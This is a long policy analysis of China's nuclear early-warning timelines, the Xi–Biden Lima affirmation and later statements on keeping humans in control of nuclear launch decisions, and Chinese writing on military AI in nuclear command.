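Xi would have 14 minutes to decide, from minute 10 to minute 24, if he relied on the satellites alone. If he waited for radar to confirm the attack and officers took a minute to compare the two reports, he would have three minutes. Cheng quotes a similar estimate from Hans Kristensen, who said that such a posture would allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation".

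Small changes in the assumptions could leave Xi much less time to decide. If sending the order and launching took ten minutes instead of six, the deadline would come at minute 20, just as the radar made its first detection. Xi would then have to decide on satellite data alone or absorb the attack. A missile fired from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, which would put the deadline at minute 9, before he had heard the report.

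Getting the required agreement to a launch could use up the time available. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program*, repeats her earlier finding that members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the CMC must agree. Xi would have to consult seven people: the six other members of the Standing Committee chosen in 2022 and General Zhang Shengmin of the CMC. At 30 seconds each, this would take three and a half minutes, which is longer than he would have after radar confirmation. Unless he could decide alone or had their agreement in advance, he would have to act without waiting for radar. Cheng thinks he would be reluctant to give officers the authority to launch instead.

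Software could speed up some of these steps, but the warheads would not come into radar range any sooner. Cutting the first check and the report to Xi from six minutes to one would give him five more minutes to consider the satellite warning, but no more time after radar confirmation. Automating the steps after his decision would help more. If carrying out the order took three minutes instead of six, his time after confirmation would double from three minutes to six. A leader therefore has a reason to automate the execution of his orders even if he trusts his officers.

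China may not intend to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues think the silos and sensors might only be meant to let it disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. They also point out that the silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Xi would therefore be less afraid of losing the silo missiles before any nuclear attack, which removes one reason to fire them early in a conventional war.

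### How often a warning would be real

Even a very good warning system can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that China's system detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false alarm in any month. The chance that a given warning is real is:

(chance of attack × 0.99) ÷ (chance of attack × 0.99 + chance of no attack × 0.001)

If the chance of an attack in a given month of a severe crisis were 1 in 1,000, there would be 1,000 attacks in a million such months. The system would detect 990 of them and also produce 999 false alarms, so a warning would be real about half the time.

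In calmer times, the chance of an attack in any given month might be 1 in 100,000. Over a million such months, there would be 10 attacks, nearly all of which the system would detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of warnings would be real, even though the sensors were as good as before.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show why raising the detection rate hardly helps. Going from 99% to 99.99% leaves the peacetime result at about 1%, because the errors come from months with no attack. To make a peacetime warning even 50% likely to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 a month, or one every 8,300 years, which is too rare for any country to confirm by running the system and waiting.

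False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, and warnings would then be less trustworthy than the first example suggests. Cheng lists misidentifying conventional missiles among the risks of early warning counterstrike, and many such missiles could be in the air during a war over Taiwan. If the monthly false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 100 while the chance of a nuclear attack stayed at 1 in 1,000, only about 9% of warnings would be real.

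To guard against false alarms, the United States requires two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar, to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. If the two never failed for the same reason, the chance of both giving a false alarm in the same month would be one in a million. With the same peacetime chance of attack, a double warning would be real about 91% of the time. But if one false alarm in ten had a cause that affected both, such as a fault in shared software, only about 9% of double warnings would be real.

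China has both kinds of sensor, but the Jamestown Foundation thinks it probably does not require them to agree. Chinese researchers are working on systems that merge data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Merging can cancel out errors in one sensor and keep the system working if another fails. But a leader who sees "attack, high confidence" may not be able to tell whether two sensors detected missiles independently or one bad signal dominated the result. The evidence is indirect, coming from research papers rather than China's operating rules, and Jamestown says it cannot be highly confident.

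### What this means for automatic launch

A system that fired on every warning would turn each false alarm into a nuclear attack. With the peacetime figures above, a launch system that relied on a single warning system and stayed switched on for ten years would have about an 11% chance of launching by mistake. The chance of a real attack over the same period would be about 0.1%. A mistaken launch would also break China's promise of no first use, since its "counterstrike" would be the first nuclear strike of the war.

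Using launch on warning only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter, would reduce the risk considerably. At the crisis figures, the chance of a mistaken launch over one month would be about 1 in 1,000, the same as the chance of an attack. That is still far too high a risk for a country that can wait. If Xi ignored a real warning, China would lose many of its silos, but some of its mobile missiles in tunnels would almost certainly survive, whereas acting on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

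Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person knows something the sensors do not, so a leader who has three minutes and sees only the computer's assessment adds little. A leader who has just spoken to the American president, or who knows there is no crisis, can reasonably doubt a warning the computer rates as certain. Programmers could give the software an estimate of how likely an attack is, but they would have no good data to base it on, and the likelihood could change within hours.

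No public evidence shows that China plans to automate the decision to launch. The Jamestown Foundation judges automated retaliation unlikely, and cites a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* that used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against it. According to Perry World House, governments have found it easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. China is more likely to leave the decision to a person who relies on software to determine whether an attack is under way. If China's satellites detect missiles before its radars can, that person may have to choose between trusting the software and waiting until there is almost no time left to launch.

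## What Xi has agreed with American presidents about human control

Xi and Biden made their affirmation about human control of nuclear weapons on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Peru. The Lima affirmation is the closest Xi has come to ruling out letting a machine decide on a launch. It is one sentence in each government's readout, or account of the meeting, so what it commits China to depends heavily on the wording.

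### The wording at Lima

The White House readout has three sentences on AI. The leaders affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety. They also affirmed the need to "maintain" human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Finally, they stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

China's main account of the meeting appeared in English as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and in Chinese in a report by Han Mo and Yang Yijun for Xinhua, the state news agency. About three and a half hours after the English version, the ministry posted *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson listed the "common understandings" from the meeting.

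| Account | AI risks and safety | Verb for human control of nuclear use | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Included | "affirmed" | Included |
| China, main readout in English | Missing | "stressed" | Missing |
| China, main readout in Chinese | Missing | "should maintain" | Missing |
| China, spokesperson's overview | Included | "affirmed" | Included |

All four accounts include the nuclear point, and the English versions match almost word for word, which suggests that diplomats settled the text before the meeting. The switch between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little, because the clause has no such verb of its own in the Chinese report. Han and Yang's one long sentence on AI opens with the two countries' dialogue on governing AI and ends with 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English readout puts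 this clause in a separate sentence that doesn't mention AI, which loosens the link between the two.

The main Chinese report left out the sentence on military AI, so its readers would not have learned that Xi had taken any position on the subject. Yet the spokesperson listed military AI among the common understandings. When a point is missing from a Chinese readout, Xi may still have agreed to it.

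The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear line came last in the main body of the Chinese readout and thought this might reflect China's reluctance. The placement is weak evidence of that, since AI was the last topic in the readout.

### What "human control over the decision" covers

The English and Chinese versions both use the word "maintain", so the leaders were endorsing human control that they believed they already had. They affirmed a "need" to maintain it, which is weaker than promising that their countries will do so.

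They also left "control" undefined. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to define which actions a human must oversee. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons, where interpretations also differ widely.

This matters because a government could describe two different arrangements as human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a comparison of national policies last reviewed in July 2026, includes terms for both. With a human "in the loop", a person has to select the target and authorize the attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. If a hypothetical system launched ten minutes after a warning unless Xi cancelled, he could stop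 the launch as long as he could be reached. But if he were dead or his line to the command centre were down, the missiles would fire without anyone having chosen to fire them.

The sentence also doesn't specify which human must make the decision. A colonel with advance permission to launch would satisfy it as well as Xi would. China's own rule that only the CMC can order a launch keeps the decision from the colonel, and the Lima agreement adds nothing to that rule.

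Besides warning, assessment and recommendation, the Lima affirmation does not cover conventional strikes. Software could plan and start one by itself without breaching the affirmation, even if the strike were a salvo of DF-26s that an enemy might mistake for nuclear missiles. The affirmation also does not cover ending a nuclear war. It concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas American policy has since 2022 required a human for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

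Finally, the texts include no way to check compliance. They do not provide for inspections, exchanges of information about command systems or a procedure for raising complaints.

### Why China agreed in Lima after declining in Seoul

The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise two years earlier. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they wrote that they "will maintain" human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and recommendation, and "executing" covers relaying the order and launching the weapons.

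In the same paper, the three governments also said their procedures would give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. This promise may matter more for a leader facing a false alarm. The Lima agreement has no equivalent, so a country could comply with it even if its nuclear posture left its leader almost no time to think.

Even the 2022 wording allows AI in nuclear command, because an officer who reads a computer's assessment and passes it on is involved in informing the decision. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, found that all five valued AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. They also accepted the idea of keeping humans in the loop, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it.

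China took longer than the United States, Britain and France to endorse any statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden did not reach an agreement on it when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva the following May, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). In September 2024 a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced a non-binding "blueprint for action". About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the three Western powers were the only permanent members of the UN Security Council to sign it.

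Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, according to the White House transcript. A reporter asked whether China had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing and said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not reached at Woodside.

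The wording may explain the change. The Seoul blueprint repeated the 2022 formula about "informing and executing" decisions, which the Lima sentence omits. A government that wanted to automate its warning systems or the relay of its orders could accept the Lima sentence but be wary of the blueprint. But the blueprint calls only for human control and "involvement" in those steps, and the United States signed it while planning to use AI in some of them. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country with close ties to China, also endorsed it.

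The setting probably mattered more. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. In Seoul, China would have been one of dozens of signatories to a long document that its main rival supported. In Lima, Xi agreed to a single sentence directly with President Biden, at a meeting where he was also urging Biden to treat China as an equal. If this is right, neither China's earlier refusal nor its later agreement is good evidence of whether it wanted to automate a launch at the time.

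Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. He worried instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he described the affirmation as a basic principle on which they could build.

### Three meetings with Trump

Biden left office two months after Lima, and Sullivan acknowledged that he had no assurance Trump would carry the affirmation forward. The American part of it remains in place. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump's administration promised in its report to the 2026 review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the president's decisions. That promise covers American forces and does not depend on China.

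Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the May summit they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Among arms control specialists, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Xi uses the phrase more loosely. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026) reports that in September he described the aims of strategic stability as cooperation, measured competition, manageable differences and the prospect of peace. In July China's foreign ministry referred to an "important consensus" on AI between the two leaders, The Beijing News reported in *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). That consensus could be a principle like the one agreed in Lima or merely a decision to keep talking.

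The September visit produced more definite agreements. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The only reference to nuclear weapons in Xinhua's list is to Iran's promise not to develop them.

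A channel for AI incidents could still help with a nuclear false alarm, since calling the other side is one of the few ways to check a computer's warning within minutes. The channel would work only if the officials at each end know about military systems and can reach their leaders quickly. The published list does not define an AI incident, so a fault in an early-warning system might not count as one.

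At the White House talks on 24 September, Xi said humans should keep control of AI technology. He went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither Chinese account includes the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons.

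### Did Xi agree to a limit on "major military actions"?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much broader understanding. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

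These versions differ in scope. "Always" and "any military decisions" would cover even a single drone choosing a target. "Major military actions" would cover a missile salvo against an airfield but probably not the drone. The version about launching an operation is the narrowest, because a commander could start an attack and then let machines choose every target.

No official text from either government seems to confirm any of them. The Chinese readout doesn't mention military action. According to the readout, Xi said that both countries should keep AI under human control, but what the two sides agreed on was an action plan for the relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports the agreement on the action plan. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military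 AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The table lists Bessent's account alongside the other statements, including a Chinese government white paper on arms control from November 2025. In the white paper, which the Arms Control Association quotes, China called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control.

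| Statement | Which weapons | What a human must do | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Western powers, 2022 | Nuclear | Control and take part in informing and executing the decision | Not a party |
| Lima, 2024 | Nuclear | Control the decision to use them | Published in its own readout |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "Relevant" systems | Control them and bear responsibility | Its own text |
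| Xi in Shenzhen, 2026 | None named | Keep AI as a whole under control | Published in its own readout |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | All, in "major" actions | Be "involved" | No known confirmation |

Bessent's version is broader than the one agreed in Lima because it includes conventional war, where China is much more likely to use autonomous systems. It is also weaker, because someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, a staff officer who loaded the target list the night before would count as involved.

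In September, an American account of what China had accepted proved substantially right. Before the visit, Bessent said that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a communication mechanism, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. A reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm this, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later, China's own list of outcomes included the channel, although without the word "hotline".

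The other episode went less well for the American side. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reported. The reply was polite, but China did not adopt the term. In Yang and Wang's report from Shenzhen two months later, Trump says "super intelligence" (超级智能) and Xi says "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), at most three paragraphs apart.

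The disagreement over the name also makes it unclear, legally and in practice, what Bessent's limit covers, because the limit applies to decisions made by "SI". If "SI" is just another name for AI, the limit covers ordinary targeting software. If China ever took the term literally, the limit would apply only to machines more capable than people, which would exclude most military software.

Xi probably did tell Trump that humans must control AI, and he may well have agreed when Trump or an aide applied the idea to war. The lack of Chinese confirmation does not rule this out, since China's main Lima readout also omitted a point about military AI that Xi had accepted. But a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that point within hours. Until a Chinese official does something similar for Shenzhen, Bessent's interview is evidence of what American officials think they heard, and only slight evidence that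 Xi accepted a limit on conventional strikes.

### China's record in larger forums

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea were among those that voted against it, but China was not. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, says every state with nuclear weapons either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

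A vote on this resolution is a poor guide to what a government would let a machine do, since the three Western powers voted against a demand for human control only three years after promising it themselves. China's abstention is therefore weak evidence that it is closer to the majority than the United States is. The text also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear powers tend to dislike other states setting terms for their arsenals. China may have abstained because it shares this dislike but prefers not to be seen voting no.

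The Assembly has also voted on military AI more generally. In a 2024 committee vote, 165 countries supported a resolution on the subject, Russia and North Korea opposed it, and six countries abstained, according to the United Nations. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it voted in favour unless it missed the vote. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States joined Russia in opposing a resolution on the same subject in November 2025. The committee still passed it by 166 to 5. These resolutions encourage states to discuss the risks and do not restrict any weapon, so states give up little by supporting them.

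The votes and what happened in Seoul suggest that China is willing to endorse general caution about military AI but avoids multilateral texts that deal with its nuclear command.

China had a chance to repeat the Lima sentence to a wider audience at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association quotes or cites passages on human control from the reports that the United States, Russia and France submitted. Russia wrote that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field. For China, the Association cites Lima and the 2025 white paper instead. In its April 2026 report, China promised strict execution of the CMC's orders, which implies human control but doesn't mention machines. This is weak evidence that Beijing did not use the conference to build on Lima.

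### Constraint, restatement or signal

The affirmation could modestly constrain China. Xi's words carry unusual weight inside the Chinese system, so an officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to explain why it did not contradict him. A future leader would also face embarrassment if such a system came to light. But the affirmation covers only the last step of a launch and sets no penalty for a breach, and Xi can reinterpret it whenever he likes.

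The sentence can be read as a restatement of existing practice, requiring almost no change from China. Chinese rules already reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the leadership, and most warheads were in storage, where no computer could have launched them. The word "maintain" fits this reading, as does Sullivan's remark that there was no imminent risk. But this reading does not easily explain why China held out for months. The most likely reason is that accepting the sentence meant discussing nuclear weapons with Washington, which Beijing had been avoiding.

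Xi's affirmation of human control was also a diplomatic signal. He gave it to Biden two months before Biden left office, at a meeting both sides were using to steady relations before Trump returned. The affirmation let China appear responsible on AI without accepting any limit on the size of its arsenal.

Restatement seems to be the best description of what Xi agreed to, and signalling the best explanation of when he agreed to it. A rough calculation shows how little a cheap statement should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thought there was an 80% chance that China's leaders had firmly decided against automating the launch decision. Suppose too that 90% of governments that had decided this would make such a statement, but so would 70% of governments that wanted to keep the option open. Then:

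(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.84

The affirmation would raise the observer's estimate from 80% to 84%. If others could easily detect a violation, fewer governments with something to hide would make such a pledge. If only 20% of them did, it would raise the estimate to about 95%. The percentages are invented, but the difference between 84% and 95% illustrates why the pledge should be checkable.

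### Making the pledge checkable

Inspectors cannot verify human control the way they count missiles. The software that relays an order after a leader approves it may be almost identical to software that sends the order by itself, and an engineer could switch from one to the other after the inspectors left. No government would show a rival the code that controls its nuclear forces, because the rival could find a flaw and use it to block a launch. Most proposals would therefore have governments explain more about their procedures.

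The obvious first step is to agree on a list of actions that a person must perform. SIPRI argues that it matters how nuclear-armed states define the process leading up to a decision on nuclear use, because they have not settled where human oversight must apply. China and the United States could, for example, each declare that a person must confirm any warning before it reaches the leader, and that no order takes effect merely because a time limit has run out. The second declaration would rule out the ten-minute system described above. Outsiders could not verify either declaration, but a precise promise is harder to reinterpret than "human control", and a defector or a leaked document could more easily expose a breach of it.

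The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) proposes that nuclear states regularly examine their own safeguards in "fail-safe" reviews and be more open about them. It suggests that Britain tell its public and Parliament more about this work, that the three Western powers report on it jointly in the treaty forum, and that Britain put it on the agenda of the five nuclear-weapon states. China could take part without revealing any codes, by stating that it had carried out a review and listing the questions covered. The weakness is that each government would be assessing itself. A review might still be useful, even if its results stayed secret, because it could uncover a dangerous arrangement that the leaders did not know about.

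*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, a paper for the Nautilus Institute, considers a treaty on nuclear command systems unlikely and instead recommends a non-binding code modeled on the Hague Code of Conduct on missile proliferation. The five nuclear-weapon states could discuss such a code in their dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which began in 2009. The Future of Life Institute points out that this dialogue does not cover AI in nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The AI Dialogue that China and the United States agreed on in September is the most promising place for such discussions to begin, if Beijing agrees to discuss nuclear weapons there.

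An inspector can see whether a missile has a warhead on it, so separate storage of warheads can be verified in a way that software cannot. Suppose China declared its 320 new silos free of warheads but had secretly armed 32 of the missiles in them. Inspectors who opened ten silos at random would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one armed missile. If they opened twenty, the chance would be nearly nine in ten.

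China would probably refuse inspections. Its leaders have long relied on secrecy to protect a smaller force, and the United States would learn from inspections which silos were worth attacking. The assurance would also last only until a crisis, when China would fit the warheads to its missiles and send the inspectors away.

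## Chinese writing on AI in nuclear forces

China publishes very little about its nuclear command system, so outsiders also study what its officers and scholars write about AI. Much of that writing is about the United States. Chinese authors worry that American AI could find China's missiles and help destroy them before China could retaliate. They also see uses for AI in China's own forces, mostly in warning and sorting intelligence. The main surveys of this literature cite no Chinese author who wants a machine to decide on a launch.

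### Who is writing

| Group | Examples | How close they are to nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Shen Jian, disarmament ambassador; Chen Yixin, state security minister | They speak for the government but do not command nuclear forces |
| Military researchers | Academy of Military Science; National University of Defense Technology | They work for the PLA and may know its plans, but their articles are not orders |
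| State think tanks | Zhang Gaosheng, China Institute of International Studies | They advise officials, mostly on diplomacy |
| University scholars | Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua; Jiang Tianjiao, Fudan | They meet American experts but probably know little about launch procedures |

The officials have said the least about nuclear forces. In June 2026 Shen told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could make miscalculation and escalation more likely, and that weapons should stay under human control. In September Chen wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role in war to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports both statements. Neither official specified what AI may do in China's own nuclear command.

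### The New York Times review

On 23 November 2026 *The New York Times* published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Buckley also interviewed experts and former American officials, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. He found that Chinese military researchers feared AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told him that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for the missiles to survive.

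The studies were both civilian and military, and some concerned China's own weapons. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) describes work on how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past an enemy's defences. In 2026, two Chinese military institutes also published an analysis of the danger that AI would amplify false data.

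Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". China's mobile missiles could still escape a strike after such a quick decision. Suppose a launcher drives away at 60 kilometres an hour, or one kilometre a minute, as soon as an American satellite spots it, and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. With the slower decision, the launcher would be 45 to 60 kilometres away when the warhead landed. With the faster one, it would be about 31 kilometres away, still well outside the blast. To hit it, the United States would have to keep tracking the launcher and correct the missile's aim, or predict where the launcher would stop. China therefore has more reason to fear AI that finds and follows launchers than AI that speeds up a president's decision.

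Buckley's review is good evidence that some Chinese specialists have this fear. As Noude points out, it does not show that AI can already locate the missiles, and it contains no official statement from Beijing. It is also hard to tell from such a review how many specialists disagree. What a reviewer finds also depends on the question he asks. For example, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown University study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, looked for obstacles to military AI and found many complaints about China's own shortcomings.

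An earlier *New York Times* article based on dozens of PLA reports and studies suggested that China might be making a "major shift" in its nuclear doctrine. The Union of Concerned Scientists checked the Chinese sources and found little evidence of such a shift, as it explained in *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article*. The 2026 review is more likely to be right, because it claims only that researchers are worried, and other surveys of Chinese writing have found the same worry.

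### AI in warning and assessment

Chinese authors see the strongest case for AI in early warning. According to a 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence*, commanders could have too much information to decide quickly, and AI could give leaders more time by screening the data and separating real warnings from false ones. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* summarizes the article and adds that scholars expect AI to suggest possible responses to an attack. A leader would still choose among them, so this is decision support, but it involves the software much more directly in the decision than screening does.

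Some Chinese scholars think better information would make the nuclear balance safer. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that when nuclear powers distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions, more efficient reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, also cites a 2022 article by an academic at Dalian Maritime University, who thought AI could make early warning more reliable and help countries verify compliance with arms control agreements.

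The objections are mostly about data. Chinese authors, like Horowitz and colleagues, worry that a model would have too little real data to learn from. They also describe how an enemy could work out how the model weighs evidence, then deceive it by showing it some things and hiding others. For example, if the model treated bombers leaving their bases at night as a sign of attack, an enemy could fly them every night until the model, or the officers using it, stopped treating the flights as a warning. In 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology also warned that someone could make a fake video of a country's leaders and leak it to a rival's intelligence service.

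Lora Saalman, a specialist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued in 2018 that Chinese analysts worried more that their sensors would miss a real attack than that they would raise a false alarm. The fear made sense for a country with a small arsenal and very limited early warning. It is also a reason to want AI, which might detect a faint signal that a person would overlook. But a system that reacts to fainter signals usually produces more false alarms.

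Since then China has put early-warning satellites into orbit, which makes it less likely to miss a large missile attack. Chinese authors have also written more about enemies deceiving warning systems. A country that fears only missing an attack would make its sensors more sensitive, but one that also fears deception has a reason to keep people checking them. Saalman's later work has moved from Chinese fears to Chinese equipment, and her 2026 survey, which relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the systems in which China uses AI for situational awareness and decision-making.

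### AI in targeting and communications

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao set out the fear about targeting in a 2025 article for *Global Review*, a Shanghai journal. According to Yuan's survey of Chinese-language writing, *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), the danger has two parts. American AI could help find launch sites on land and at sea for precise conventional or nuclear weapons to destroy. It could also improve missile defences, which would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived.

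A 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* suggested that drone swarms might get through air defences and attack missiles, command posts and warning systems. It called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War idea that each side could destroy the other. Other Chinese experts had already doubted this in 2020, pointing out that drones with conventional explosives cannot break open a hardened silo, have less range than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to reach launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean.

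Progress in AI since 2020 has weakened only some of these objections. Better software does not increase the explosive charge or fuel that a small drone can carry. But AI has improved at tasks such as searching thousands of satellite images for a truck, so the sceptics' case now depends more on the protection that caves and silos provide than on the difficulty of the search.

Chinese analysts disagree, for similar reasons, about whether drones could track submarines. Some think cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages that submarines must use, then identify and follow them. Others doubt that any navy could deploy enough drones to cover the sea. The question matters more to China than to the United States because China has six missile submarines and the United States has 14. A scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations also noted that China's boats perform worse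 than those of other nuclear powers.

Targeting AI in China's own weapons is mostly for guidance. Saalman lists precision guidance and manoeuvring in the DF-26 missile and in hypersonic glide vehicles. A missile would make an autonomous decision to use force if it searched an area and picked its own target, but not if it only steered around an interceptor after someone had fired it at a chosen target.

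Chinese writers discuss communications mainly as a target for enemy attack. The National University of Defense Technology analysts warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear systems quickly, before the victim knew who was responsible. They thought this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially for a country that launches on warning. Chinese writers mostly propose ordinary remedies. The *Journal of Intelligence* article recommends more backup links, defences suited to each system, and networks whose layout is harder for an outsider to predict. AI could also help by searching China's own networks for flaws before an enemy finds them.

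### The decision to launch

In Yuan's survey, Chinese analysts have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command, which they think should centre on people. They give four main reasons: AI makes errors that nobody can predict or explain; faster decisions make miscalculation more likely; corrupted data could cause unintended escalation; and autonomous weapons pose their own risks.

Two of the works that Yuan cites for this, by Yang Zhirui and by Lu Chuanying, appeared in December 2024 and February 2025, just after Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision. A Chinese author who recommended automatic launch after that would have been contradicting him. Earlier writing is therefore better evidence of what specialists themselves thought, and it also opposes automatic launch. The 2021 *PLA Daily* article that used old false alarms to argue against automated retaliation appeared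 more than three years before Xi's statement.

Rejecting automatic launch still allows many other uses of AI in nuclear forces. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic". He wants China and the United States to consider the benefits of using it and to agree on what is off limits. Qi Haotian, another contributor, thinks AI's influence on human decisions is a harder problem than the launch button. AI will be "embedded" at many points in systems that combine people and machines, he argues, and leaders may rely too heavily on its recommendations or on staff who do.

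The American expert Philip Reiner made nearly the same point to *The New York Times*, saying that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch. Specialists in the two countries therefore seem to agree about where the danger is. The Chinese writers say much less about which steps before the decision a person must perform.

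### Fire sooner, or hide better

The fears about American AI in Chinese writing do not all support the same response. They could push China's leaders towards firing sooner, with more automation and less time for Xi to think, or towards hiding their missiles better so that he can wait.

| What Chinese writers fear | A reason to respond faster | A reason to hide and wait |
|---|---|---|
| American AI finds mobile launchers | Missiles that cannot hide are safest if fired early | More movement, decoys and tunnels might defeat the search |
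| American leaders decide in 90 seconds | China would have less notice of an attack | Hidden missiles do not depend on notice |
| False data misleads China's computers | Almost none | A leader who can wait has time to find the mistake |
| A cyberattack cuts off the missile force | Orders must go out before the links fail | Backup links and couriers could still carry an order later |

Qi describes the first pressure as a "use it or lose it" dilemma, in which the weaker side doubts that its missiles will survive and so feels pushed to fire them. He treats this as a theoretical risk and, to address it, proposes that the two countries promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first.

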